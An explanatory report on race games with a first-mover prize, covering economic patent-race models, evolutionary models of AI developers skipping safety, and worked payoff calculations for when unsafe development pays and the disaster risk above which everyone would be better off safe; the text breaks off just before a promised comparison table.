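# Races with a first-mover prize: how a small lead can decide the outcome, and when safe behaviour is better for all

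## What is a race game?

A race game is a game of many rounds in which players advance towards a target and the first to arrive takes most or all of a prize. For example, two developers might each be about 100 steps away from a product that both want to launch. The first to launch collects the prize, and the other gets none of it, even after doing nearly the same work and finishing only a little later. Economists have studied such races since the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. Since 2019, researchers in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population, have applied the idea to the development of artificial intelligence.

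In every round, the two developers make some progress and may earn a small income, the round benefit b, by selling early versions of the product. The prize for reaching the target first, B, is far larger than b. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) added a choice about safety. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round for precautions and approvals, and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, with s above 1, but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained in the race. The race length, W, is the number of rounds an always-safe developer needs to reach the target. The disaster risk, p_r, is the probability that a developer who is unsafe in every round suffers the disaster; one who is unsafe half the time runs half the risk.

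### Best replies and equilibria

A payoff table shows how each developer's earnings depend on what the other does. In the table below, two developers each choose once between safe and unsafe, and the possibility of disaster is left out for now. The numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is what the developer whose choice names the row earns, and the second is what its rival earns.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
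|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Unsafe | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the choice that earns a developer the most against a given choice by its rival. If the rival is safe, being unsafe earns 5 instead of 3. If the rival is unsafe, being unsafe earns 1 instead of 0. Unsafe is the best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only one in this table is for both to be unsafe and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were safe. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The developers can end up with the worse outcome even if both understand the table and neither has bad intentions.

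If an unsafe developer has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, its payoff of 5 falls to 2 on average (0.4 × 5), and its payoff of 1 falls to 0.4.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Unsafe | 2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The best reply to a safe rival is now to be safe, which earns 3 rather than 2, while the best reply to an unsafe rival is still to be unsafe. So there are two Nash equilibria, a good one where both sides are safe and a bad one where both are unsafe. The game has become a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them could catch a hare alone. A promise to be safe is worth nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it, but in a stag hunt each side wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other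 to do the same. When players are unsure of each other, it matters a lot which strategy is risk dominant, meaning that it earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either one. In the second table, the risk-dominant strategy is to be safe, which earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1.2 for being unsafe.

A repeated game is the same game played many times by the same players, who can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the rival is conditionally safe, meaning that it starts safe and then copies whatever the other developer did in the previous round. Over ten rounds of the first table, a developer who is always safe against this rival earns 10 × 3 = 30. A developer who is always unsafe earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Staying safe earns more because the rival retaliates against unsafe behaviour, even though each round is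 a prisoner's dilemma.

A race resembles a repeated game but differs in two ways. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, point out that in the standard repeated game all players collect their benefit in every round, whereas racers collect at different speeds. A race also has a finish, and the payment there can exceed all earlier payments combined, so the other players may have little left to take away in retaliation.

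### Threats that nobody would carry out

Races unfold over time, and Nash equilibrium is too permissive a test for games that do. Suppose that only one of two developers can make money. Developer A decides in public whether to go on or quit; developer B sees this and then decides. (These numbers are invented too; A's payoff comes first.)

| | B goes on | B quits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes on | −1, −2 | 5, 0 |
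| A quits | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

B vows to go on whatever happens. If A believes the vow, quitting earns it 0 and going on earns it −1, so A quits and B collects 4. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the vow is empty, because once A has gone on, B would lose 2 by keeping it and so would quit. Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such cases by requiring each player's plan to be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The only outcome here that meets this requirement is for A to go on and B to quit. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), impose the same requirement on firms racing for a patent. Without it, they note, a firm that is behind could scare off the leader with an empty vow to go on.

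The usual way to find such equilibria is backward induction, which means solving the end of the game first and working back. Osborne (2004) solves a small race this way in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player may stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to finish wins a prize worth between 6 and 7, and the loser gets nothing. If both players are one step from the finish, whoever has the turn takes the step and wins. If the player with the turn has two steps to go and the rival has one, taking a single step would let the rival finish first, so the player pays 4 to take both steps and gains at least 2 overall. These results then help to solve positions further from the finish.

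Some threats remain credible under this treatment. When both of Osborne's players are four steps away, the first to move takes two steps, and the other ought to give up. If the second player takes two steps instead, the first should pay another 4 and finish, even though it will have spent 8 on a prize worth less than 7. Finishing leaves it with a loss of between 1 and 2, while stopping would leave it with a loss of 4, because the money already spent is gone either way. A rival that foresees this has good reason not to move.

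### Three meanings of "first-mover advantage"

People use "first-mover" to mean moving first, being ahead or arriving first, and they can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

Moving first means choosing before the rival does and letting the rival see the choice. In Stackelberg's model of two firms in one market, which Osborne also solves, the firm that moves first earns more than it would if both chose at the same moment. In an example worked from his formulas, the price starts 12 above the cost of making a unit and falls by 1 for each unit that either firm sells. If the firms choose their output at the same moment, each sells 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first, it sells 6 units and earns 18, while the other sells 3 and earns 9. In other games, moving second can be better. Osborne describes two lobby groups that pay three legislators for their votes, one group after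 the other, with a legislator who gets equal offers siding with the second group. Each group values its bill at 300. If the first group spends 300 or less, the second can win by matching the two lowest offers for at most 200, so the first group spends nothing and loses the vote.

Being ahead describes a firm's position during the race. Fudenberg and colleagues count a firm as ahead if it would have less expected time left until discovery than its rival when both spend the same amounts. Because discovery depends partly on luck, a firm can be behind on this measure and still win the patent.

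Of moving first, being ahead and arriving first, only arriving first earns the prize. This is what Han and colleagues mean by the first-mover advantage of unsafe developers. In their race, developers choose at the same time in each round, so nobody moves first in Stackelberg's sense. Nobody starts ahead either, and an unsafe developer arrives first because it is faster. Whether a small lead decides a race is a separate question, which depends on how being ahead affects who arrives first.

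How much the runner-up gets also varies. The early patent models assumed a winner-takes-all race, in which the runner-up gets nothing, according to Reinganum's (1989) survey, *The Timing of Innovation*. But Fudenberg and colleagues say that a patent does not generally prevent imitation, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, cites several studies which found that patents give little protection in many industries. A contest can still be a race if the winner takes only most of the reward, as long as the reward drops sharply between arriving first and arriving just after. In the race of Han and colleagues, the first developer to arrive takes the whole of B, or half of it in a tie, but both developers collect some of the round benefit on the way, and the loser keeps what it has collected.

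### Two traditions

Economists who study patent races ask which firms invest and which drop out. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered identical firms that each pay once, at the start, for a random completion date. A larger payment makes an early date more likely, and the earliest date wins. He found that with more rivals each firm spends less, yet the first discovery comes sooner, and that more firms enter than would be best for them all. Lee and Wilde (1980) had firms pay continuously until one succeeded, and Reinganum (1982) let them vary their spending over time. In all these models, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery. Fudenberg and colleagues objected that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. In later models, as Gilbert recounts, firms accumulate experience or pass through stages, so a firm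 can pull ahead. Under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start makes the rival drop out, which economists call epsilon-preemption.

The evolutionary tradition is much younger and studies which strategy spreads when players copy the successful. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first, but their model does not follow how teams change their strategies over time. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts laid out the evolutionary programme in 2019. In the full version, written with Francisco Santos, a population of 100 players meets in pairs to race. Some are always safe, some always unsafe and some conditionally safe. Players tend to imitate those who earned more, with an occasional error or experiment. They need no foresight, so a strategy that earns more than its rivals can take over even if it leaves the whole population poorer. The economists'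 firm, by contrast, drops out because it can see how the race will end. Real companies both plan ahead and copy rivals, so neither picture is obviously the right one. The evolutionary work also does not establish that AI developers are in fact racing. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, has "an Idealised AI Race" in its subtitle, and its abstract leaves open whether the race is real but warns that believing in one can have consequences of its own.

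### A running example

Using a single set of numbers makes the later arguments easier to follow. Most of these numbers come from Han and colleagues, and the payoff units are arbitrary.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Race length, in rounds for a safe developer | W | 100 |
| Prize for arriving first | B | 10,000 |
| Benefit shared in each round | b | 4 |
| Cost of being safe, per round | c | 1 |
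| Steps per round when unsafe | s | 1.5 or 1.01 |
| Disaster risk | p_r | left open |

Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, 25 times the round benefit. This is a short race, meaning that B/W far exceeds b. It would be a long race if the target were a million rounds away, because the same prize would then be worth 0.01 per round and the developers would have more reason to care about their regular income.

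Two of the settings differ from the published ones. Han and colleagues include a chance that somebody catches an unsafe developer in any given round, in which case it earns nothing from its product in that round. They set this chance to 0.1 or 0.5 in the runs with these numbers. The running example sets it to zero, so the disaster risk is the only deterrent to unsafe development. The second change is the added speed of s = 1.01. A developer with s = 1.5 covers the distance in 100/1.5, or about 67 rounds, and beats a safe rival by a third of the race. At s = 1.01 it takes 100/1.01, or about 99 rounds, and wins by about one round. Han and colleagues do not round these times, and they split the prize only in an exact tie, so in their model the faster developer takes all of B in both cases.

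## When does a small head start decide a race?

A small head start can decide a race when the firm behind can see that it will never take the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues proved this for two firms competing for the same patent. In their first model, a firm pays a constant cost for as long as it does research, and its chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with the total time it has spent on the research. Firms cannot speed up their research, and a firm that stops cannot restart.

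The result requires three conditions: a firm researching alone must expect a profit, two firms that both carry on until one makes the discovery must both expect a loss, and one firm must have entered before the other. The game then has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the early firm does the research and the late firm drops out immediately. The length of the head start makes no difference, so even a day would be enough. This preemption is surprising because discovery is random, and a firm that entered one day late would have almost an even chance of winning the patent if it stayed.

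### Why the late firm drops out at once

As long as both firms keep researching, the gap in experience between them stays the same. Research loses money on average at first, while the chance of discovery is low, and makes money later. Both firms' prospects therefore improve with time, but the early firm reaches each level of experience first, including the level at which it would make a profit even if its rival never quit.

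The table below gives invented figures for each firm's expected profit from a given date onwards, assuming that neither has made the discovery by that date and neither ever quits.

| | Early firm | Late firm |
|---|---|---|
| From today | −2 | −4 |
| From two years from now | 1 | −1 |

Two years from now, the early firm will stay whatever its rival does. The late firm would lose by staying, so it will quit. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those two years pass without a discovery, that the early firm loses 2.8 on average during them, and that having the field to itself afterwards is worth 5. By outlasting its rival, the early firm can expect 0.8 × 5 − 2.8 = 1.2. It will therefore stay today, even though it would lose 2 if both firms raced to the end. The late firm can work out that if it starts, it will lose 3.2 on average over two years and then quit, so it never starts.

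If the early firm's break-even point is far off, we can apply the same reasoning backward from that point in short steps. Just before the late firm is due to quit, the early firm has only a little longer to hold out, so it does. The late firm's position is therefore hopeless slightly earlier, and it would quit then instead. Repeating this step moves the late firm's exit back to the start of the race.

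Economists already knew that a tiny lead could decide a race without any luck in it. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that adding luck alone is not enough to keep the follower in the race. In their model, the late firm can win by luck while still behind, but it can never leapfrog its rival, which means overtaking it in expected progress, because the rival's experience grows as fast as its own. The late firm's chance of a lucky win is not worth the cost of the research.

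The condition that both firms would lose money if both raced to the end is just as important. If both could make a profit, the late firm would stay in and accept the slightly worse odds.

### What one step is worth

Real firms can usually speed up by spending more. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm decides in every period whether to take no steps, one step or two steps towards the discovery. Two steps in one period cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm with no rival would take one at a time. Each firm sees what its rival did only after the period ends. The first to finish wins the prize. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

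Suppose the prize is 12, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 2.5. (These numbers, and the calculations that follow from them, are worked out here from the rules of the model.) When both firms are one step from the end, they face these payoffs:

| | Rival takes one step | Rival takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 5, 5 | −1, 9.5 |
| Two steps | 9.5, −1 | 3.5, 3.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Although one step is enough to finish, taking two is each firm's best reply to either choice by the other. So both firms take two steps, and being level is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 to each.

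Now suppose that one firm has one step to go and the other has two. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower quits | Follower takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes one step | 11, 0 | 5, 3.5 |
| Leader takes two steps | 9.5, 0 | 9.5, −2.5 |

In every cell of this table, one firm would do better by switching. If the follower quits, the leader prefers to save money by taking one step. If the leader takes one step, the follower prefers to sprint and force a tie. If the follower sprints, the leader prefers to sprint too, and if the leader sprints, the follower prefers to quit. In equilibrium, each firm therefore chooses at random. The follower quits with a probability q that leaves the leader indifferent between its two options, so 11q + 5(1 − q) = 9.5, which gives q = 0.75. The leader takes one step with a probability p that leaves the follower indifferent, so 6p − 2.5 = 0, which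 gives p of about 0.42.

A one-step lead therefore raises a firm's expected profit from 3.5 to 9.5, while the follower's falls to 0. The follower ties only if it sprints when the leader does not, which happens about 10% of the time (0.25 × 0.42). It wins half of those ties, so it wins the patent about 5% of the time.

A firm that is two steps behind always quits. Even if it sprints while the leader takes one step, it will still be behind in the next period, and its position will still be worth nothing. The leader can then go at the cheaper pace. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) finds a similar pattern in contests where players can take risky shortcuts. The follower gambles while the lead is small and drops out once it is large.

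The same method gives the values further from the end.

| Steps left for the leader | Value of being level, to each firm | Value of a one-step lead | Chance that a firm one step behind quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 93% |
| 3 | 1 | 8.35 | 90% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 100% |

With two steps left, the leader can secure 9.5 by sprinting. A single step gives it 10 if the follower quits and 2.5 if the follower sprints and draws level. If the follower quits with probability q, the two choices are equally good on average when 10q + 2.5(1 − q) = 9.5, so q is about 0.93. With three steps left, sprinting gives the leader 8.5 if the follower quits and 7 if the follower sprints too, while a single step gives it 9 if the follower quits and 2.5 if the follower sprints. The averages are then equal at q = 0.9. With four steps left, the follower has no reason to try to catch up,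 because doing so would take 2.5 off its payoff and being level with three steps left is worth only 1.

In this example, a one-step lead decides the race four steps from the end, but on the last step the outcome is still uncertain. A follower that draws level early still has to pay for an expensive sprint afterwards, while one that draws level at the finish wins half the prize on average.

That sprint is wasteful for the firms. Two level firms with four steps to go each take two steps per period for two periods, and together they spend 10 on a prize of 12. A lone firm would spend only 4 but take four periods. Raising the prize increases the waste because firms can afford to sprint for longer. It also keeps close followers in the race, though a firm two steps behind still quits. If the prize doubles to 24, a firm one step behind will still fight when the leader has seven steps left, compared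 with three when the prize is 12.

### Overtaking unseen

The follower in this race has a chance only because the leader cannot see it sprinting. If the leader could, it would sprint too and stay ahead, so the follower would have no reason to try.

The less time a leader takes to find out what its follower has done, the smaller the lead it needs to decide the race. In one period, a sprinting follower can gain at most one step on a leader moving at the slower speed. Fudenberg and colleagues cut the period in half, so that a firm can take half a step for half the original cost of one step, or a full step for half the original cost of two. In the example, these would cost 0.5 and 1.25. The follower can now gain only half a step before the leader finds out, so a firm that is a full step behind is certain to quit. If the delay is halved again, a lead of half a step is enough. As the delay approaches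 zero, so does the lead that decides the race, and firms compete only when they are exactly level. With a short enough delay, a small lead can therefore preempt rivals even when firms are free to change their speed.

In this model, the follower's position is always worth exactly nothing, however small the gap. The paper does not claim that this is true in general. If discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough, being behind can still be worth something, and more than one firm can expect a profit.

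*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a delay of this kind to study AI firms that could agree to pace their development. A firm sees its rival's internal capabilities only when the rival deploys them. A longer lag allows a firm to build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Secrecy helps a firm pull ahead in this race, and helps the follower catch up in the 1983 race, because the other firm reacts too late.

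### Overtaking by luck

A follower can also overtake if the research has several stages. Suppose a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on a patentable design. The follower may make the preliminary invention first, which puts it in front. In the first model, a lucky follower could win the race but could never take the lead while the race was still going.

Suppose a patent race has two stages. Each takes five years on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. The first stage costs 8 a year, the second costs 10 a year, and the patent is worth 100. There is no interest. A firm with no rivals expects to spend 40 on the first stage and 50 on the second, leaving a profit of 10.

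If two firms race and neither ever quits, one of them completes a stage every two and a half years on average. Together they spend 16 a year while both are in the first stage, or 40 on average, and 18 a year while one is in each stage, or 45 on average. Half the time, the firm that is behind completes the first stage before its rival finishes the second. They then spend another 50 on average while both are in the second stage, which adds 25 to the expected total. That total is 110 for a prize of 100, so each firm expects to lose 5.

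As in the first model, a lone firm would profit and two rivals that never quit would both lose money. Yet both firms enter, because they know the race will in effect end when one of them makes the preliminary invention. The other firm could try to catch up, but being level in the second stage is worth only 25 (half of the prize, minus 25 in costs). With a success rate of one in five per year, trying to catch up is worth 5 a year and costs 8, so the firm that is behind quits. The leader can then expect a profit of 50, which is the prize of 100 minus 50 in costs. The first stage therefore becomes a race of its own with a prize of 50. Each firm has an even chance of winning it and spends 20 on average, which leaves an expected profit of 25 − 20 = 5.

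Entering a year earlier gives a firm no advantage in this example, because its chance of success does not grow with experience. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a first stage in which it does grow, so the late firm is behind. Depending on the costs and probabilities, the late firm may drop out at the start, stay for a limited time in the hope of making the preliminary invention early, or stay indefinitely. If it makes the invention early, its rival gives up. If the invention comes later, the rival may have enough experience to prefer to stay, and the invention is worth less.

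### Winners who race as if they were alone

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied a contest for a single prize that goes to the first player to finish. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if there were no rival. When competition does change the winner's behaviour, it does so only in the first stage. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they make progress, so a player that starts slightly behind may still win. For patents, they conclude that an established monopolist may have little reason to react to a potential competitor.

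Osborne uses backward induction to solve a simplified version of this model, in which two players take turns. In this race, a one-step lead is decisive at some positions and makes no difference at others. A player two steps from the finish beats one three steps away, whoever moves first, because only the closer player can finish in a single turn. When the players are one and two steps away, whoever moves first wins. The same pattern repeats further back. A player four steps away beats one five steps away regardless of who moves first, but when the players are three and four steps away, the first to move wins.

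In every case only one player moves and the other gives up. The winner usually takes one step at a time, as it would without a rival. It can go this slowly because it would speed up if the rival tried to compete. When both players are three steps from the finish, the first to move wins by taking three single steps at a total cost of 3. If the rival took a step in between, the winner would have to take two steps at once, and its total cost would rise to 5.

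Osborne asks what happens if the first player can never owe more than 3, which is all that it spends in the original race. By this report's calculation, it loses, so a leader may need access to money it will never spend in order to keep its lead. Under this limit, the first player can no longer afford to take two steps at once, so its rival can answer its first step and overtake it for a total of 5, less than the prize is worth. Foreseeing this, the first player does not move, and the rival reaches the finish unopposed.

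These clear-cut outcomes depend on everyone knowing how far a given effort will take them. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), progress depends partly on luck, and both players keep competing. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) draws the same contrast between the two models, saying that rivals quit as soon as one firm is ahead in the 1985 race, but not when the length of each step is uncertain.

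*Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) treats the 1987 model as a tug-of-war, in which two sides fight a series of battles until one leads by enough wins. It removes luck again by giving each battle to whichever side spends more. The two sides then spend seriously in at most two neighbouring positions, called tipping states. From many other starting points they spend almost nothing, even if the imbalance is small.

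The tipping states can be closer to one end than the other. Konrad and Kovenock call a side advantaged if the value it places on the prize, discounted for each battle it still has to win, is higher than its rival's value discounted in the same way. Suppose a rope has nine positions between the two ends, the prize is worth 150 to side A and 100 to side B, and the discount is 10% per battle. If A needs six more wins and B needs four, the prize is worth 150 × 0.9⁶ = 80 to A and 100 × 0.9⁴ = 66 to B, so A is advantaged although it is behind. If A needs seven wins and B needs three, the values are 72 and 73, so B is advantaged. When both sides are patient, valuing the prize more can matter more than being ahead. With a discount of only 1%, for example, A would be advantaged even if it needed nine wins and B needed one.

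### Does the leader pull away?

In many industries, one race follows another, and the leader after the first may not win the next. Economists use two terms for these outcomes, and *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) takes both from work by Vickers. In increasing dominance, the leader tries harder and tends to stay in front, while in action-reaction, the follower tries harder and the lead tends to change hands.

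Rasmusen's explanation is that a leader might try harder than a follower because keeping its lead lets it avoid more intense competition later. In his model, two players share a fixed income, and each can be ahead, level or behind. They compete hardest when they are level, since each then has something to gain and something to lose. As an invented example, suppose that moving from behind to level, or from level to ahead, adds 5 to a player's income, and that each player will spend 2 on effort next period if they are level and 1 if they are not. A leader that holds off its rival keeps 5 in income and saves 1 in effort, so it has 6 at stake. A follower that catches up gains 5 in income but spends 1 more on effort, so it has only 4 at stake.

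This argument is sound for two periods. For longer games, it depends on a step whose proof Rasmusen marked as flawed in a draft he later abandoned. It also assumes that a follower must draw level before taking the lead. Rasmusen shows that if a player who is behind can take the lead with one success, the leader and the follower make the same effort. This leapfrogging removes the leader's extra motivation, much as it removes the follower's reason to quit in a patent race.

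In other models, the leader has different reasons to try harder. In one by Grossman and Shapiro, which Rasmusen summarises, the leader spends more because it is closer to the finish. In one by Gilbert and Newbery, a monopolist outspends a newcomer if a monopoly with both technologies would earn more than two competing firms. In a 1985 model by Reinganum, however, the firm with the current technology spends less on the next one than a newcomer does, because success would replace income it already has.

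Rasmusen attributes Reinganum's result to timing: research spending in that model determines how soon the next discovery comes, and a leader whose old product still earns money has less reason to hurry that discovery. He adds that the biggest difference from his own model is that Reinganum's leader starts the next race with no advantage over the other firms. Vickers found that the lead tends to alternate if total industry profits rise when the firm that is behind improves its technology. The leader tends to pull away if the firm that is behind earns nothing in any case. Rasmusen concludes that there are too many influences for any single model to show whether leaders or followers generally try harder.

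### What the result requires

A tiny lead can drive a rival out only if the firms can see each other's progress, because a firm that does not know it is behind has no reason to quit. Even seeing that progress may not be enough, because Osborne suggests that both players might stay active if neither knew the other's costs. Each could hope that the other was the weaker one until it had seen enough to judge.

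The effect of visibility depends on the kind of race. In the model of Hopenhayn and Squintani, firms keep improving an invention and choose when to patent it. If each can see the other's progress, both patent early for fear of coming second. If progress is secret, they wait longer. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), visibility can help both firms to stop. Neither firm has a head start and both advance at the same speed, but each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end all profits for both. Beyond a certain point, each would prefer to stop if the other did too. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by that point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow. If each finds out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

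The leader also has to be able to stay in front. Long delays in observing a rival or breakthroughs that reverse the order can prevent this. But a race with several stages does not always give the follower a chance. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the first stage is itself a race, whose prize is the profit the winner can expect from the second. If firms can compete hard enough to use up all the profit in that prize, a small lead can again decide the race at the start.

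Finally, the firm that is behind has a reason to leave only if a race between the two is unprofitable. This condition fails in the running example, where two safe developers each earn 1 per round (half of the round benefit, minus the cost of safety) even if they never win the prize. An unsafe developer does not pay that cost. Disaster aside, neither developer has a reason to drop out, however far behind it falls, so the prize goes to whichever covers the distance faster.

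## How does skipping safety win the prize, and at what disaster risk does it leave everyone worse off?

In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, a developer that always skips safety is faster than one that always acts safely, so it always finishes first and keeps the prize unless it has a disaster. If both developers skip safety, they finish at the same time and split the prize, but each has risked a disaster. Whether this leaves them worse off than two safe developers depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the time they saved is worth.

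### What one round pays

In each round, the two developers divide a market worth b = 4 in proportion to their speed. Two developers with the same speed get 2 each. If both are safe, each pays the cost of safety, c = 1, and keeps 1. If only one is safe, the unsafe one takes s = 1.5 steps for each step the safe one takes, so it gets 60% of the market, or 2.4. The safe one gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for safety.

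The table shows what the developer named in each row earns from one round, leaving out the prize and the possibility of disaster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A developer that skips safety does better whether its rival is safe or unsafe. Two unsafe developers also do better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma yet. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) points out, about a version of this race for people and language models, that the only drawback of being unsafe comes later, as the risk of a disaster accumulates.

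### What the whole race pays

Han and colleagues measure a developer's success by its average payoff per round, so they divide the prize by the number of rounds it takes to win. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Adding the income of 1 that each receives every round brings the average to 51 per round.

An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes after 100/1.5, or about 67 rounds, and takes all 10,000. This is worth 150 per round, or B divided by W/s, which simplifies to sB/W. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain the term in the same way in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Speed gives the unsafe winner three times the 50 per round that a safe developer gets in a tie. It takes the whole prize instead of half, which doubles its payoff per round, and it finishes in two thirds of the time,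 which multiplies that payoff by another 1.5.

Adding the round income of 2.4 brings the total to 152.4, which the developer keeps only if it avoids a disaster. If the disaster risk is 0.6, it has a 40% chance of keeping the total, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 152.4 = 60.96.

When an unsafe developer wins the race, its safe rival has covered only 67 of the 100 steps, gets no part of the prize and averages 0.6 per round. If both developers are unsafe, they tie after 67 rounds and split the prize, so each gets 75 per round from the prize plus 2 in round income. After allowing for the disaster risk, each expects 0.4 × 77 = 30.8 per round.

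These are the general formulas, again for the developer named in the row:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/2W + b/2) |

With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, they give:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
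| Always unsafe | 60.96 | 30.8 |

Even when being unsafe carries a 60% chance of losing everything, a developer earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe (60.96 against 51) or unsafe (30.8 against 0.6). This is a prisoner's dilemma, since two unsafe developers earn 30.8 each but would earn 51 each if both were safe.

Adding back the chance of getting caught, which the running example sets to zero, would change little. When an unsafe developer gets caught, its safe rival takes the whole market of 4 in that round. If this happened half the time, the unsafe developer's round income would fall from 2.4 to 1.2 and the safe developer's would rise from 0.6 to 1.8, so safety would pay better in that round. But over the whole race, the unsafe developer would still expect 0.4 × (150 + 1.2) = 60.48, hardly less than before, because almost all of the money in a short race is in the prize.

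### What happens to a prize that a disaster destroys

The safe developer's payoff of 0.6 depends on Han and colleagues' assumption that nobody gets the prize if the unsafe winner suffers a disaster. The safe developer, still 33 steps from the target, cannot carry on and collect it.

Suppose that it could. (The calculations in this paragraph and the next are this report's own, and they leave out the round income.) A safe developer would then win 10,000 after 100 rounds if its unsafe rival had a disaster. The chance of that is 60%, so staying safe would be worth 60 per round on average. Being unsafe as well would earn it less. It would have a 40% chance of avoiding a disaster, and would then get 150 per round if its rival had one and 75 if not, for an average of 0.4 × (0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 75) = 48. So the best reply to an unsafe rival would be to stay safe.

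A developer facing a safe rival would still do best by being unsafe, so in equilibrium one developer would be safe and the other unsafe. This is a game of chicken, and it arises only if disasters are fairly likely. With s = 1.01 and a disaster risk of 0.1, a safe developer waiting for its rival to fail could expect a payoff of only about 10 per round, compared with about 50 if it was unsafe too. Whether a high-risk race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on whether a safe developer can still win after an unsafe one has failed.

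### How one round in a hundred takes the whole prize

An unsafe developer does not need to be much faster. With s = 1.01, it finishes in 99 rounds, and its safe rival would need 100. If the disaster risk is 0.1, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.99 |
| Always unsafe | 92.7 | 47.25 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, although the unsafe developer is only 1% faster. The cause is easiest to find by starting with two safe developers and changing one thing at a time for one of them. (This breakdown is made here from the formulas above.)

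| Change | Payoff per round after the change |
|---|---|
| None: both developers are safe | 51 |
| It stops paying for safety | 52 |
| It gets a slightly larger share of the market | 52.01 |
| It finishes one round sooner but still shares the prize | 52.51 |
| It takes the whole prize | 103.01 |
| It runs a 10% risk of losing everything | 92.71 |

The savings and the extra speed together add about 1.5, while not having to share the prize adds 50.5. This gain is the same for any lead, however small, because the developers share the prize only in an exact tie. Making the unsafe developer's speed even closer to 1 would not remove the temptation, because the developer's payoff before the disaster risk would fall towards 102, still twice what it would earn in a tie.

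The temptation disappears if the prize follows the same rule as the round income. Suppose that the developers divided the prize in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer would then get 50.25% of it, worth 50.75 per round, and after adding its round income and allowing for the disaster risk it could expect 0.9 × (50.75 + 2.01) = 47.5. That is less than the 51 it would earn by staying safe. With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, the same change would cut the unsafe developer's payoff from 60.96 to 36.96, so it would prefer to be safe there too. (Both figures are worked out here.)

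By the same formulas, a developer with a safe rival gains by being unsafe with s = 1.01 as long as (1 − p_r) × 103.01 is more than 51, which is true for any disaster risk below about 0.505. The developer would therefore accept an even chance of losing everything to finish a single round sooner. With s = 1.5, it would accept a risk of up to 0.665. The temptation is even greater with more developers, because a safe developer that ties with four others gets only a fifth of the prize. With five developers and s = 1.01, one of them would gain by being unsafe while the other four are safe at any disaster risk below about 0.81.

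### The risk above which everyone would be better off safe

To find the collective threshold, we compare two safe developers with two unsafe ones. All-safe is better for both developers if

B/2W + b/2 − c > (1 − p_r) × (sB/2W + b/2).

With s = 1.5, the left side is 51 and the right side is (1 − p_r) × 77. They are equal when the disaster risk p_r is 1 − 51/77, or about 0.338. Above this risk, both developers would earn more if both were safe.

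In a short race, the prize is so large that we can ignore the round income and the cost of safety. The condition is then B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Since B/2W appears on both sides, it cancels out and leaves 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For s = 1.5, this gives a collective threshold of one third, close to the exact figure. The table compares the two at different speeds. The exact figures are calculated here from the inequality above.

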